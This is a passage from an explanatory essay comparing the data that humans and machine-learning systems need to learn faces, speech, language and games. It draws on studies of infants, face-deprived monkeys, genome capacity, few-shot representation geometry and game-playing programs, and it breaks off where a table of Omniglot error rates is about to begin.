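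However, the retinal figure measures information, while two bytes per token measures storage space. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a four-letter token holds about four bits, not the 16 used to store it. The ten trillion tokens therefore hold five terabytes of information, and the child receives 17 times as much.

A third approach gives the opposite result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister of tasks such as typing, perception and memory, which found that the information that changes the outcome flows at only about ten bits a second. At that rate, a four-year-old's waking life comes to 72 megabytes, far less than any large text collection. But this rate measures how fast people make distinctions that affect what they do, and someone can learn from a scene without acting on it. It is therefore a poor estimate of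 how much a child takes in, though it does suggest that most of the signal from the retina may never affect behaviour.

### The same comparison in different units

In the table, a ratio above 1 means the machine had more data. Wherever a row uses a text collection, its size is ten trillion tokens.

| Data | Person | Machine | Machine ÷ person | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, by people | 5,000 known to an adult | 2 million in the cleaned WebFace set | 400 | Jenkins and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
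| Faces, by images | 620 hours × 3,600 seconds × 25 frames = 56 million by 11 months | 42 million in the same set | 0.75 | Jayaraman and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| Speech, to age 10 | 10,000 hours | 680,000 hours for Whisper | 68 | Moore; Radford and colleagues |
| Speech, to age 80 | 150,000 hours | 680,000 hours for Whisper | 4.5 | Moore; Radford and colleagues |
| Words, to age 3 | 40 million at most | 10 trillion tokens | 250,000 | Frank; Patel |
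| Words, to adulthood | 200 million | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 | Patel |
| Vision to age 4, at 10 bytes per fibre | 1,152 terabytes | 20 terabytes of text | 0.017 | Le |
| Vision to age 4, at 10 bits per fibre | 86 terabytes | 20 terabytes of text | 0.23 | Koch and colleagues |
| Behaviour to age 4, at 10 bits a second in all | 57.6 million seconds × 10 bits = 72 megabytes | 20 terabytes of text | 280,000 | *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* |

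A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the two ratios for words are about a third too high. Changing the unit of comparison has a much larger effect. A baby under a year old has had more frames of faces in view than the cleaned WebFace set has images, but an adult knows only one four-hundredth as many people as the set includes.

The best unit for measuring data depends on the task. To tell strangers apart, a learner has to know how people's faces differ, so the number of people seen is probably a better measure than the number of frames. For coping with changes in light and angle, the number of different views matters more. By either measure, the gap between people and machines in face and speech recognition is usually a factor of tens or hundreds, much smaller than the factor of 50,000 or more for language models.

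### Whether sensory data should count

One objection to counting visual input in bytes is that consecutive moments are nearly identical. The learning bounds described earlier assume independent examples, and two frames of the same face a twenty-fifth of a second apart are far from independent. Jayaraman and colleagues analysed one frame every five seconds and found the same patterns with one every ten. Sampling every five seconds reduces the baby's 56 million frames to about 450,000. The WebFace set is slightly smaller than the full set of frames but 94 times as large as this sample.

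LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because the network learns by predicting a missing part of the data from the rest, as wav2vec 2.0 does with hidden stretches of sound. If the parts were unrelated, the network couldn't do this. This is a good reason not to treat repeated views as worthless, but a thousand nearly identical frames are still less informative than a thousand different scenes, so a byte count overstates what the child can learn.

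Patel makes a stronger objection. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, even counting all sensory input, which is still far below a language model's training set. More importantly, people who are blind or deaf may lack skills that depend on the missing sense, but they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Nearly all the bytes in estimates like LeCun's are visual. If blind people can learn to reason, talk and plan without that visual data, it cannot be the main reason people need so few words to learn these things.

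One reply is that people born blind still have a rich supply of data. Touch and movement teach them that objects have shapes, stay where someone puts them and fall when dropped, so other senses supply much of what sight teaches about the world, at far fewer bytes per second. Blind children also hear speech and spend their days with people who respond to them. We can conclude from their learning that a large stream of visual data is unnecessary, but not that text alone would be enough.

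Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. But sign languages are complete languages, and a deaf child with signing parents has conversations all day. Deaf children who get little access to any language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with language. This suggests people can do without sound much more easily than without language and social contact.

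The argument also concerns general intelligence, not the recognition of faces and speech. Someone blind from birth does not learn to recognise faces by sight, and even a brief loss of sight in infancy can have lasting effects. Jayaraman and colleagues cite studies of adults who were born with cataracts and had them removed by the age of three months. These adults still had trouble combining facial features into a whole, although other aspects of their face perception could be normal. A comparison of how people and machines learn to recognise faces should therefore count visual experience, whatever its role in general intelligence.

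### What makes a human sample richer

A photograph in a training set has usually been cropped, aligned and labelled with a name, which makes it easier to learn from than an ordinary glimpse of a face. Children have a harder task in this respect, because they must find the useful part of their experience themselves. Dupoux's *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes a child's input, which is everything that reaches the senses, from the intake, which is the part used for learning a language. A baby in a kitchen may hear a radio, a dishwasher and two conversations, and nobody marks which sounds are words.

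Ordinary experience contains information that separate labelled photographs lack. When a mother turns her head or walks from a lamp to a window, her baby sees one face from many angles and in different light. Because the movement is continuous, the baby has good evidence, even without a label, that all these views show the same person. The makers of the WebFace set had to use celebrity names and several rounds of cleaning to work out which photographs showed the same person, and they estimate that up to 10% of the result is still wrong.

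The mother's voice, touch and smell also help the child recognise her. Using several senses can help with learning words too. A child who hears "cup" while holding one learns something about its shape, weight and use that a text-only model has to infer from other words. Frank lists sensory experience, social interaction and inherited knowledge as possible reasons children can learn from so little language, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

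Babies also see fewer people than the WebFace set contains, but they see each one many more times. Long exposure to one face teaches a baby how that face changes with expression, lighting and age, but little about how strangers' faces differ from one another. This may partly explain why people are so good at recognising friends in bad photographs and so much worse at matching strangers, while networks trained on millions of people are good with strangers.

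Finally, a child can choose what to learn next, which can greatly reduce the data needed. *EgoActive* notes that infants tend to seek out the information they need, and that adults adapt their faces and voices to them. A child who wants to know where "blue" ends and "green" begins on a scale of 1,000 shades could ask about the middle shade, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, and find the boundary with ten questions. If labelled shades arrived at random instead, the child would need on the order of a thousand.

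Adults' efforts to help children learn language may matter less than they seem to. Dupoux cites an experiment in which a word-discovery program did slightly worse on speech to children than on speech between adults. Parents separate some vowels more clearly when they talk to children, but they also vary their pronunciation more, which cancels the benefit for the program. Children may still benefit in other ways, for instance by paying closer attention.

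Feedback on the learner's own attempts looks more promising. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a small language model on 90 million words, then had it write stories that a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. After one million words of input in this second stage, its stories scored higher than those of a model trained on 500 million words without feedback.

The count of one million excludes what the small model wrote for practice, which was about 331,000 stories of up to 100 tokens each, or as many as 33 million tokens. The same larger model gave both the feedback and the final scores, so the small model may have learned what that model scores highly as well as how to write. The count also excludes the vastly larger amount of text that the larger model learned from. Counts of the words a child has heard likewise leave out the decades of experience that the child's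 teachers bring.

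## What evolution supplies before learning starts

Counts of what people have seen and heard start at birth or later, so they leave out the hundreds of millions of years over which natural selection shaped brains. A newborn could inherit wiring that responds to certain patterns, drives that direct attention, a timetable for development, or an efficient learning rule (a way of adjusting the brain's connections after each experience). Each would be a prior that reduces the data needed later.

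Some animals inherit whole skills. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. But inheritance cannot cover details that change from place to place. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Nearly every baby will encounter faces and speech, but no gene can specify a neighbour's face or the local word for milk.

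### What newborns look at

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved drawings slowly past babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow the same features scrambled. *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention* reports that later studies found a preference for upright face-like patterns, whether the images were still or moving and whether they showed drawings or real faces.

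Most newborns in such studies have already been looking at people for several hours, so they may have learned to prefer faces. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011), Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. Both chicks and human newborns preferred a face to a noise pattern with a similar mix of coarse and fine detail.

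The inherited rule may be very crude. Newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns look nothing like a face. In one experiment, their preference for upright face-like patterns disappeared when the researchers used light spots on a dark background, which could mean that newborns need something like dark eyes on lighter skin. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* cautions that reversing the contrast may simply make the pattern harder to see.

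According to *Caucasian Infants' Attentional Orienting to Own- and Other-Race Faces*, the dominant theory proposes two systems. An inborn system called Conspec turns the eyes towards anything face-like, and a system in the cortex called Conlern learns from what the eyes then see. Conspec resembles the detector in a face recognition system, which finds faces but cannot identify them.

The early preference seems to fade. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies find no preference between one and three months of age, then find it consistently after three and a half months. Babies are hard to test at one to three months, so the studies may have missed a preference that was there. If the preference does disappear, the later interest in faces probably has a different cause, such as having learned that faces come with food and company.

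### Growing up without faces

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months, which researchers cannot do with children. He reported that the monkeys then preferred photographs of faces and could tell individual human and monkey faces apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one of the two species, they could distinguish that species' faces well but had great difficulty with the other's. He concluded that monkeys have a broad ability to process faces before they have seen any, and that experience then narrows it.

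Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, got a different result. Their staff wore welders' masks while raising three monkeys, so the monkeys saw hands, bodies, toys and the room but no faces. By about 200 days of age, brain scans of normally raised monkeys show several face patches, which are areas that respond more to faces than to objects. In the three monkeys raised without seeing faces, such responses were weak, inconsistent or missing, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places. When a picture contained both faces and hands, these monkeys looked more at the hands, while normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces.

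Arcaro and colleagues also dispute Sugita's result, because his face-deprived monkeys showed no statistically significant preference for faces or ability to tell them apart, while his normally raised monkeys showed both. With so few animals, the question remains open. *Face processing in animal models* still treats Sugita's monkeys as evidence of an inborn, coarse representation of faces, and also cites a study of three-week-old monkeys raised without faces. Arcaro and colleagues did not test their own monkeys before 90 days of age, so they could have missed a preference that lasts only a few weeks, as the preference in human newborns may.

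The two sets of results are consistent if monkeys inherit a weak early bias towards faces but need to see faces to develop specialised face patches. A critic could still argue that the patches were present at birth and disappeared from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such patches in newborns, and that a predisposition that needs experience to survive is hard to distinguish from learning.

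In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) argue that monkeys and people inherit a map of the field of view, not a face area. In newborn macaques, neighbouring cells throughout the visual system already respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. Genes set up this layout with chemical gradients, and waves of spontaneous activity refine it before birth. Cells that serve the centre of the view tend to respond to small, curved shapes, while those that serve the edges tend to respond to long, straight ones. Babies look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the central part of the map, which is best suited to them, and a face area forms there.

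This would explain how face areas could appear in much the same place in everyone without a gene for faces. It would also explain why people have areas for categories too recent for evolution to have prepared them for, such as text in people who can read and Pokémon characters in people who played the game a lot as children. It is harder to explain why people blind from birth also have responses related to faces in this part of the brain, which means that sight can't be the only source of the specialisation.

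### The timetable

When the face-deprived monkeys later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys. Timing matters in people too. The adults mentioned earlier, who had cataracts removed in infancy, still had trouble combining facial features. Richard Le Grand and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who had been born with a cataract in the left eye had this trouble, but those with one in the right eye did not. In young babies each eye sends its signals mainly to the opposite half of the brain, so the right half seems to need visual input early.

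Blurred vision may also be a useful part of the timetable. Newborns see very poorly and their vision sharpens over months, but a child whose cataracts are removed later starts with a sharper image than a newborn does. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues imitated both cases with a network for recognising faces. The network did better across a range of resolutions when it trained on blurred pictures and then sharp ones than when it trained on sharp pictures throughout, because it learned to combine information from larger parts of the face. The experiment shows that the order of the data can act as a prior, but not that babies' brains work this way.

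Some learning remains possible late in childhood. Tapan Gandhi and colleagues studied five people in India who had been blind from early life and gained sight through surgery at that age. Just after surgery they could not tell faces from other patterns, but they improved greatly over the following months. If they were born with a template for faces, it no longer helped them when they gained sight.

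### Face-selective units in networks

Experiments on artificial neural networks make it harder to treat face-selective cells as proof of an inherited face prior. In 2021 Seungdae Baek and colleagues found units that responded more to faces than to other objects in a network with random weights. The same year Shan Xu and colleagues trained a network on a large collection of photographs from which they had removed every picture containing a face. It still developed face-selective units and told faces apart about as well as a network trained on the full collection, though these units were less specialised.

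This is compatible with the monkeys' lack of face patches, even though they had seen plenty of other objects. A face patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and scattered face-selective cells would not show up on a scan. Arcaro and Livingstone mention that researchers have found such cells in macaques only five and a half weeks old, months before the patches appear. General visual machinery may therefore produce some sensitivity to faces, which experience then builds up into a specialised area.

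### Speech sounds

Babies begin to hear about three months before birth, so it is difficult to separate what they inherit from what they learn. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let babies under three days old choose between recordings of their mother and another woman by changing the rhythm of their sucking. The babies chose their mother's voice, a preference they had presumably learned, mostly in the womb.

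A preference for speech in general is more likely to be inherited, but it is broad at first. Athena Vouloumanos and colleagues found in 2010 that newborns preferred speech to artificial sounds but listened just as readily to the calls of rhesus monkeys. By three months, babies preferred speech to the monkey calls. As with faces, babies seem to inherit a tendency to attend to roughly the right material.

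Young babies can also tell many speech sounds apart. Peter Eimas and colleagues showed in 1971 that one-month-olds notice the change from "ba" to "pa", but not an equally large acoustic change between two versions of "pa". Patricia Kuhl and James Miller found in 1975 that chinchillas divide a similar pair of sounds, "da" and "ta", at nearly the same point as people do, so the babies' ability need not be an inherited adaptation to speech. Languages may instead have changed to use differences that mammals' ears already pick up easily, which would explain part of the good fit between babies and speech.

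Experience then narrows these abilities, much as Sugita reported for monkeys and faces. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees found that most babies of six to eight months from English-speaking homes could distinguish Hindi consonants that English-speaking adults confuse. By 10 to 12 months, few could. Zador suggests that inherited circuits in the brain's language areas may support fast learning of grammar and vocabulary.

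Engineers give speech recognisers a comparable head start. The spectrogram separates sound into frequency bands before training begins, much as the inner ear does.

### Raising chicks and networks on the same views

Justin Wood and colleagues at Indiana University compared animals and machines given nearly the same experience. They used chicks, which can see and walk soon after hatching. Each chick spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a computer-generated shape on a screen, turning through a limited range of angles. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, so a chick will stay near a screen where it recognises that object. In the second week, the screens showed the object from new angles, next to an unfamiliar one. Wood reported in 2013 that the chicks recognised their object even from angles that made it look very different.

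The team then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around in it would see, and trained networks on those images. In a 2023 study by Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood, the networks had no labels and learned to give similar embeddings to views close together in time. These networks were transformers, which lack the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network, but they still recognised the object from new angles. For this task, a learner needs very little built-in knowledge of vision if its experience is continuous.

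Real chicks also seem to depend on continuity. In other experiments by Wood's group, chicks that had seen an object change abruptly did not learn to recognise it from new angles. The useful prior is that successive views usually show the same thing, an assumption that takes hardly any information to state.

The researchers tested what the networks had learned by training a simple classifier on top of them with labelled images, which was help the chicks did not have. In a separate 2023 study, *A newborn embodied Turing test*, Wood's group gave simulated chicks a virtual body and a reward for curiosity, but no such classifier. The simulated chicks learned to stay close to the object but mostly recognised it only from familiar angles, whereas nearly all the real chicks also recognised it from new ones. The reward may explain this difference, since curiosity alone does not teach a network to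 treat successive views as one object. All these experiments also used a world with only one object, and recognising that object is far simpler than telling thousands of people apart.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, which makes six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, in total. Zador compares this with a complete list of the brain's connections. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection means picking one out of 10^11, which takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits:

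10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome described nothing but the brain, and that figure excludes the strength of each connection. The genome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, can instead hold more information than is needed to describe its neural connections, according to figures in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

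| | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 100 billion |
| Capacity of the genome | 25 megabytes | 0.75 gigabytes |
| Space needed to list the connections | 11 kilobytes | 460 terabytes |

The worm's genome is large enough to list its wiring about 2,000 times. The human genome can't list the brain's wiring, so it has to rely on rules, which can be very short. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Other rules can use chemical markers on cell surfaces so that one type of cell connects only to certain others.

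However, a useful recogniser can be far smaller than a brain. The smallest version of Whisper has 39 million weights, which take up 78 megabytes at 16 bits each, or about a tenth of the genome's capacity. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, which is some 60 megabytes for the entire body. This Whisper model would not fit in that space uncompressed, but it might if heavily compressed. The genome's size therefore rules out an inherited list of the brain's connections, but not an inherited face recogniser. The monkeys without face patches are better evidence against an inherited face recogniser.

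A little inherited information can also greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Under the learning bound given earlier, each correct bit of prior knowledge replaces about 69 examples when the target error is 1%, so a thousand bits, or 125 bytes, would replace about 69,000. The bound is a worst case and real savings may be much smaller, but it shows how inheritance can matter even though the genome is small. A drive to look at faces may need even fewer bits, and it works differently, by changing which examples the baby collects.

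### Compressing a network's wiring

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much of its ability a network keeps when a small "genome" has to specify its wiring. They gave every unit in the network a binary tag, roughly equivalent to the chemical markers on a cell. A second, much smaller network computed the strength of the connection between any two units from their tags. This smaller network served as the genome, because its few weights could generate all the weights of the large one.

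The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They reset the large network's weights to the small one's imperfect copy and repeated the cycle many times. Finally, they used the small network, which served as the genome, to generate a large network and tested it before any further training. Guessing among the ten categories would give 10% accuracy.

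| Task | Accuracy of a fully trained network | Compression | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98% | 322-fold | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 98% | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 89% | 92-fold | 76% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 89% | 361-fold | 56% |

So a short set of rules can specify a network that is good at a task from the start. On the photographs, the compressed networks started out more accurate than networks with random weights, but they learned no faster once the researchers allowed for that head start.

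A control experiment with the digits suggests that a network can also inherit a good starting point for learning. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but the network then learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. Shuffling preserved only the overall mix of weak and strong connections, so that mix apparently made learning faster.

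An inherited head start can also slow learning when the task changes. Networks whose genome came from handwritten digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than networks starting from scratch. But the genome from the photographs sped up learning to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although it was 92 times smaller. Most of the benefit came from the early layers. Using the genome for only the first layer or two gave faster learning than copying the original weights of those layers, while inheriting only the last two layers was worse than inheriting nothing. Shuvaev and colleagues note that early visual areas are also similar across species, while later ones are more specialised.

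The experiments differ greatly from biology. Each cycle writes what the large network has learned back into the genome, and animals cannot pass on what they learn in this way. Shuvaev and colleagues reply that natural selection can have a similar effect, because a useful skill that every generation must learn may gradually become innate. The method also achieves far less than the 600,000-fold compression the brain would need. The smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could in principle be compressed much further, but nobody knows how much of their ability would remain.

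Zador suggests that a small genome might even be an advantage, because it leaves no room for rules that work only in special cases. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so human ancestors could have evolved a bigger one. The comparison is weak support, since much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences.

### Evolution as pretraining or as designer

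People who think the human advantage in data is an illusion often say that evolution was our pretraining. Zador comes close to this view. He suggests that training a network could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as supervised learning, because a network trained from scratch has to acquire both what evolution gave an animal and what the animal learned. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals, but whatever they contributed had to fit into the genome, whereas an engineer who adapts a pretrained network usually copies most or all of its weights.

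Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that the genome is too small to hold the weights of a large model, and that evolution more likely found good hyperparameters (settings such as how fast connections change) and loss functions (formulas for what counts as an error). The equivalent of training the weights would still happen within a lifetime. Patel puts the genome at three gigabytes by counting a whole byte for each base pair. The correct figure is 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. He reports that Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist he interviewed, considers the loss functions more important than the hyperparameters.

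*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Marblestone's idea in terms of rewards such as relief from hunger or pain, social approval and curiosity. The best evidence comes from video games in which points are rare. Programs with an added reward for novelty beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known set. The essay argues that evolution needed many lifetimes to produce such drives, since each lifetime was a single trial. Engineers may be able to rediscover curiosity easily, but perhaps not the drives closely tuned to human life.

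The learning rule is the hardest candidate to assess, because nobody knows which rule the brain uses. Both this essay and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* note that the biologically plausible rules proposed so far have not outperformed backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. That counts against those proposals, but the brain may use a different rule.

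The two views of evolution lead to different predictions.

| | Evolution as pretraining | Evolution as designer of rules and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn with no experience | Can already do part of the task | Cannot do the task, but seeks out useful data |
| Animal deprived of one kind of experience | Keeps much of the skill | Fails to develop the skill |
| Material too new for evolution, such as text | Much harder to learn than faces or speech | Can produce specialised brain areas much as faces do |
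| Machine that is to learn from as little data as a child | Must first make up for the ancestors' data | Needs the right settings and goals |

The burrows of deer mice fit the pretraining column. Most of the evidence on faces fits the other column, because newborns have only a crude bias, monkeys raised without seeing faces lack face patches, and people who learn to read develop a brain area for text. Sugita's monkeys are the main exception, if his result holds. The prediction about machines is the least tested. Wood's simulated chicks had the data a real chick gets and a plausible drive, curiosity, but still did worse than real chicks. Either curiosity was the wrong goal or real chicks inherit something more.

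## How earlier learning makes later learning faster

People bring earlier learning to a new task, as well as inherited biases. An adult who sees a numbat (a small striped marsupial) for the first time has spent decades looking at other animals. A network trained on a million photographs has also learned a great deal before it is shown its first numbat. If that earlier learning has produced an internal representation in which different animals are far apart, the learner only has to find out where numbats belong in it.

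### Why a few examples can be enough

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested this with ResNet50, a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They froze its weights and gave it 1,000 new categories, two at a time. To distinguish numbats from coatis, for example, they averaged the embeddings of a few photographs of each animal to get its prototype, then assigned each new photograph to the animal with the nearer prototype.

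This procedure was right 98.6% of the time with five examples of each category and 92.0% of the time with one. Guessing would give 50%. With raw pixels or a network that had random weights, the procedure was right only about 50 to 65% of the time, so nearly all of the ability came from the earlier training. That training did not need labels, since networks trained on unlabelled photographs also did well.

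The researchers then worked out what makes a new category easy to learn. The embeddings of all possible numbat photographs form a cloud of points, and so do those of coatis. The error on numbats depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, whose main terms are

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] ÷ √[1/(D × m) + O_b/m + O_a]

Here m is the number of examples of each animal. R_a and R_b are the spreads of the numbat and coati clouds, measured as the typical distance from a photograph to its cloud's centre. S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a². D is the number of dimensions in which numbat photographs vary substantially. O_a and O_b measure how far each cloud stretches along the line between the centres. The predicted error is the share of a bell curve that lies more than SNR standard deviations above its mean, which is 16% for an SNR of 1 and 2.3% for an SNR of 2.

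If the clouds are equally spread and do not stretch along that line, the formula reduces to ½ × S × √(D × m). The table gives some invented cases.

| Distance between centres | Dimensions | Error with one example | Error with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the spread | 16 | 31% | 16% |
| Half the spread | 64 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Equal to the spread | 16 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Doubling the distance between the centres of the categories reduces the error as much as collecting 16 times as many examples. Earlier training that moves categories apart can therefore replace a lot of later data.

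Extra dimensions help by reducing the effect of each photograph's peculiarities, such as an odd pose or a shadow. In a space with few dimensions, the peculiarities of the example and the new photograph often point in similar or opposite directions, which distorts the comparison. With many dimensions, they are usually nearly at right angles, so they hardly affect it. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that many dimensions also have a drawback, because a network can separate more familiar categories if each category's cloud has few dimensions.

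The terms that the table leaves out can matter a lot. If one cloud is much wider than the other, the method makes more errors on the wider one. Given one example of each flower, ResNet50 correctly identified 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. If a cloud stretches towards the other centre, some error remains no matter how many examples the method averages. A learner can reduce that error only by finding out how the category varies as well as where its centre is.

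Sorscher and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from 168 neurons in a late stage of the macaque visual system. With five examples of each of 64 computer-generated objects, the method got 84% of two-way choices right, compared with 93% for ResNet50. The monkeys did not take the test, so the result shows only that these cells carry enough information for fast learning.

### Learning a new face

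A stranger's face is a new category too, and people need several varied photographs to learn it. Baker and Mondloch (2023), in *Unfamiliar face matching ability predicts the slope of face learning*, showed people one photograph of a stranger, then three, six and nine. After each round, they had to tell new photographs of that person from photographs of a look-alike. They improved most between one photograph and three. Going from three to six made no significant difference, and going from six to nine helped only people who were average or good at matching strangers' faces.

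The participants also rated their confidence, which let the researchers estimate familiarity and conscious recognition separately. The vague sense of familiarity tripled in strength between the first round and the second, then barely changed. The estimated chance of consciously recognising the person kept rising, from 4% after one photograph to 18% after three and 31% after nine. So a few photographs make a face seem familiar, but even nine teach people much less than they know about a friend's face. The tests also showed participants more photographs of the same person, so they had seen more than three before the second result and more than nine before the third.

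The photographs also need to come from different days. In *Multiple images captured from a single encounter do not promote face learning*, Matthews, Ritchie and colleagues (2024) gave people one photograph of a stranger, six photographs from different days, or six stills from one video interview. The six photographs from different days made people better at recognising the stranger in new photographs. The six stills gave no measurable benefit over a single photograph, even though they showed different expressions and head positions.

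This fits the geometric account, which assumes that the examples are independent. Stills from one interview share the same lighting, hairstyle and make-up, so they all come from one part of the person's cloud, and their average may be no closer to the cloud's centre than a single photograph is. However, the study used only three faces, all of white Australian women, and an earlier experiment found some learning from a single day's video. That experiment let people look at a reference photograph from another source during the test, which may have shown them how much the person's appearance could vary.

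People easily mistake changes in an unfamiliar face's appearance for differences between people. In *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, Andrews and Burton (2013) asked people to sort photographs of two strangers by identity. Those who did not know how many people were pictured made 7.5 piles on average. In geometric terms, someone who knew the two faces would have learned the shape of each face's cloud of images as well as its centre. This would explain why we can recognise friends in photographs where someone who has never met them could not.

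Once trained, a face recognition system also needs little data to learn a new face. It can enrol a new person from one photograph, and the best systems then recognise that person far more reliably than untrained people match strangers' faces.

### What people bring to a new video game

Because researchers cannot remove what an adult has already learned, they can instead design a task where that knowledge doesn't help. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. They did not tell players the goal. They then changed the game's appearance but not its layout or rules, and had a different group of 120 people play each version.

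| What the graphics hid | Average time | Average deaths in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| What each object was | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| What the player could stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| What each object was, and which shapes were objects at all | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 minutes | 40 |

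Drawing keys and spikes as plain coloured blocks, which hid what the objects meant, made people a little over twice as slow. Hiding every visual cue at once made them about 11 times as slow. They moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. Very general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

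The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers tested one on a smaller game. The program had no earlier experience, only a built-in reward for curiosity. Hiding the meaning of objects, which shapes were objects, or what it could climb made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat a pattern the same way anywhere on the screen.

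Visual priors do not seem to explain the whole difference in speed. The program needed about four million actions to finish the small game, while people needed about 3,000, or just under a minute of play. At that rate, 20 minutes of the harder, fully disguised game is about 60,000 actions, still far fewer than four million. Even in the disguised game, though, people knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they struggled to finish, though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times.

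Prior knowledge can also make people worse at a game. In another small game, the screen showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program similar assumptions

If assumptions about objects and goals help people learn quickly, a program that starts with them should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called EMPA, which treats a game as a set of objects, rules for what happens when they touch, and conditions for winning and losing. EMPA keeps track of which rules best fit what it has seen. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch. It then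 uses its best guess at the rules to simulate possible moves and choose a plan.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, using a score that rewards finishing more levels in fewer steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games and did better than people on about two-thirds. A standard deep learning program, which started from scratch, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as a typical person. The deep learning program took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished the rest.

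The learning bound discussed earlier helps explain the speed. With ten kinds of object, EMPA chooses among about 3.6 × 10^37 possible games. Identifying one of them takes only about 125 bits of information, so a fairly small number of informative events can be enough. A network with millions of adjustable weights must narrow down a far larger set of possibilities.

EMPA had two advantages over people. It received the objects and their positions as symbols, while people had to find them on a screen. It also expressed its guesses about the rules in the same language that the designers had used to write the games, so the correct rules were always among the possibilities. EMPA is good evidence that suitable assumptions can reduce the data needed by a factor of a thousand or more, but its designers wrote those assumptions by hand, so it does not show how a machine could learn them.

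### New letters from one example

Brenden Lake and colleagues designed a task to compare how well people and machines learn from a single example. It uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The learner sees one unfamiliar character and has to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. Before the test, a program can practise on the characters of 30 other alphabets.

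Lake's own program describes a character as a sequence of pen strokes built from smaller movements. It uses recordings of people writing to learn which movements are common and how strokes usually join, so it only has to work out which strokes probably produced a new character. The error rates in the table come from *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), except those in the last two rows, which come from *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021).

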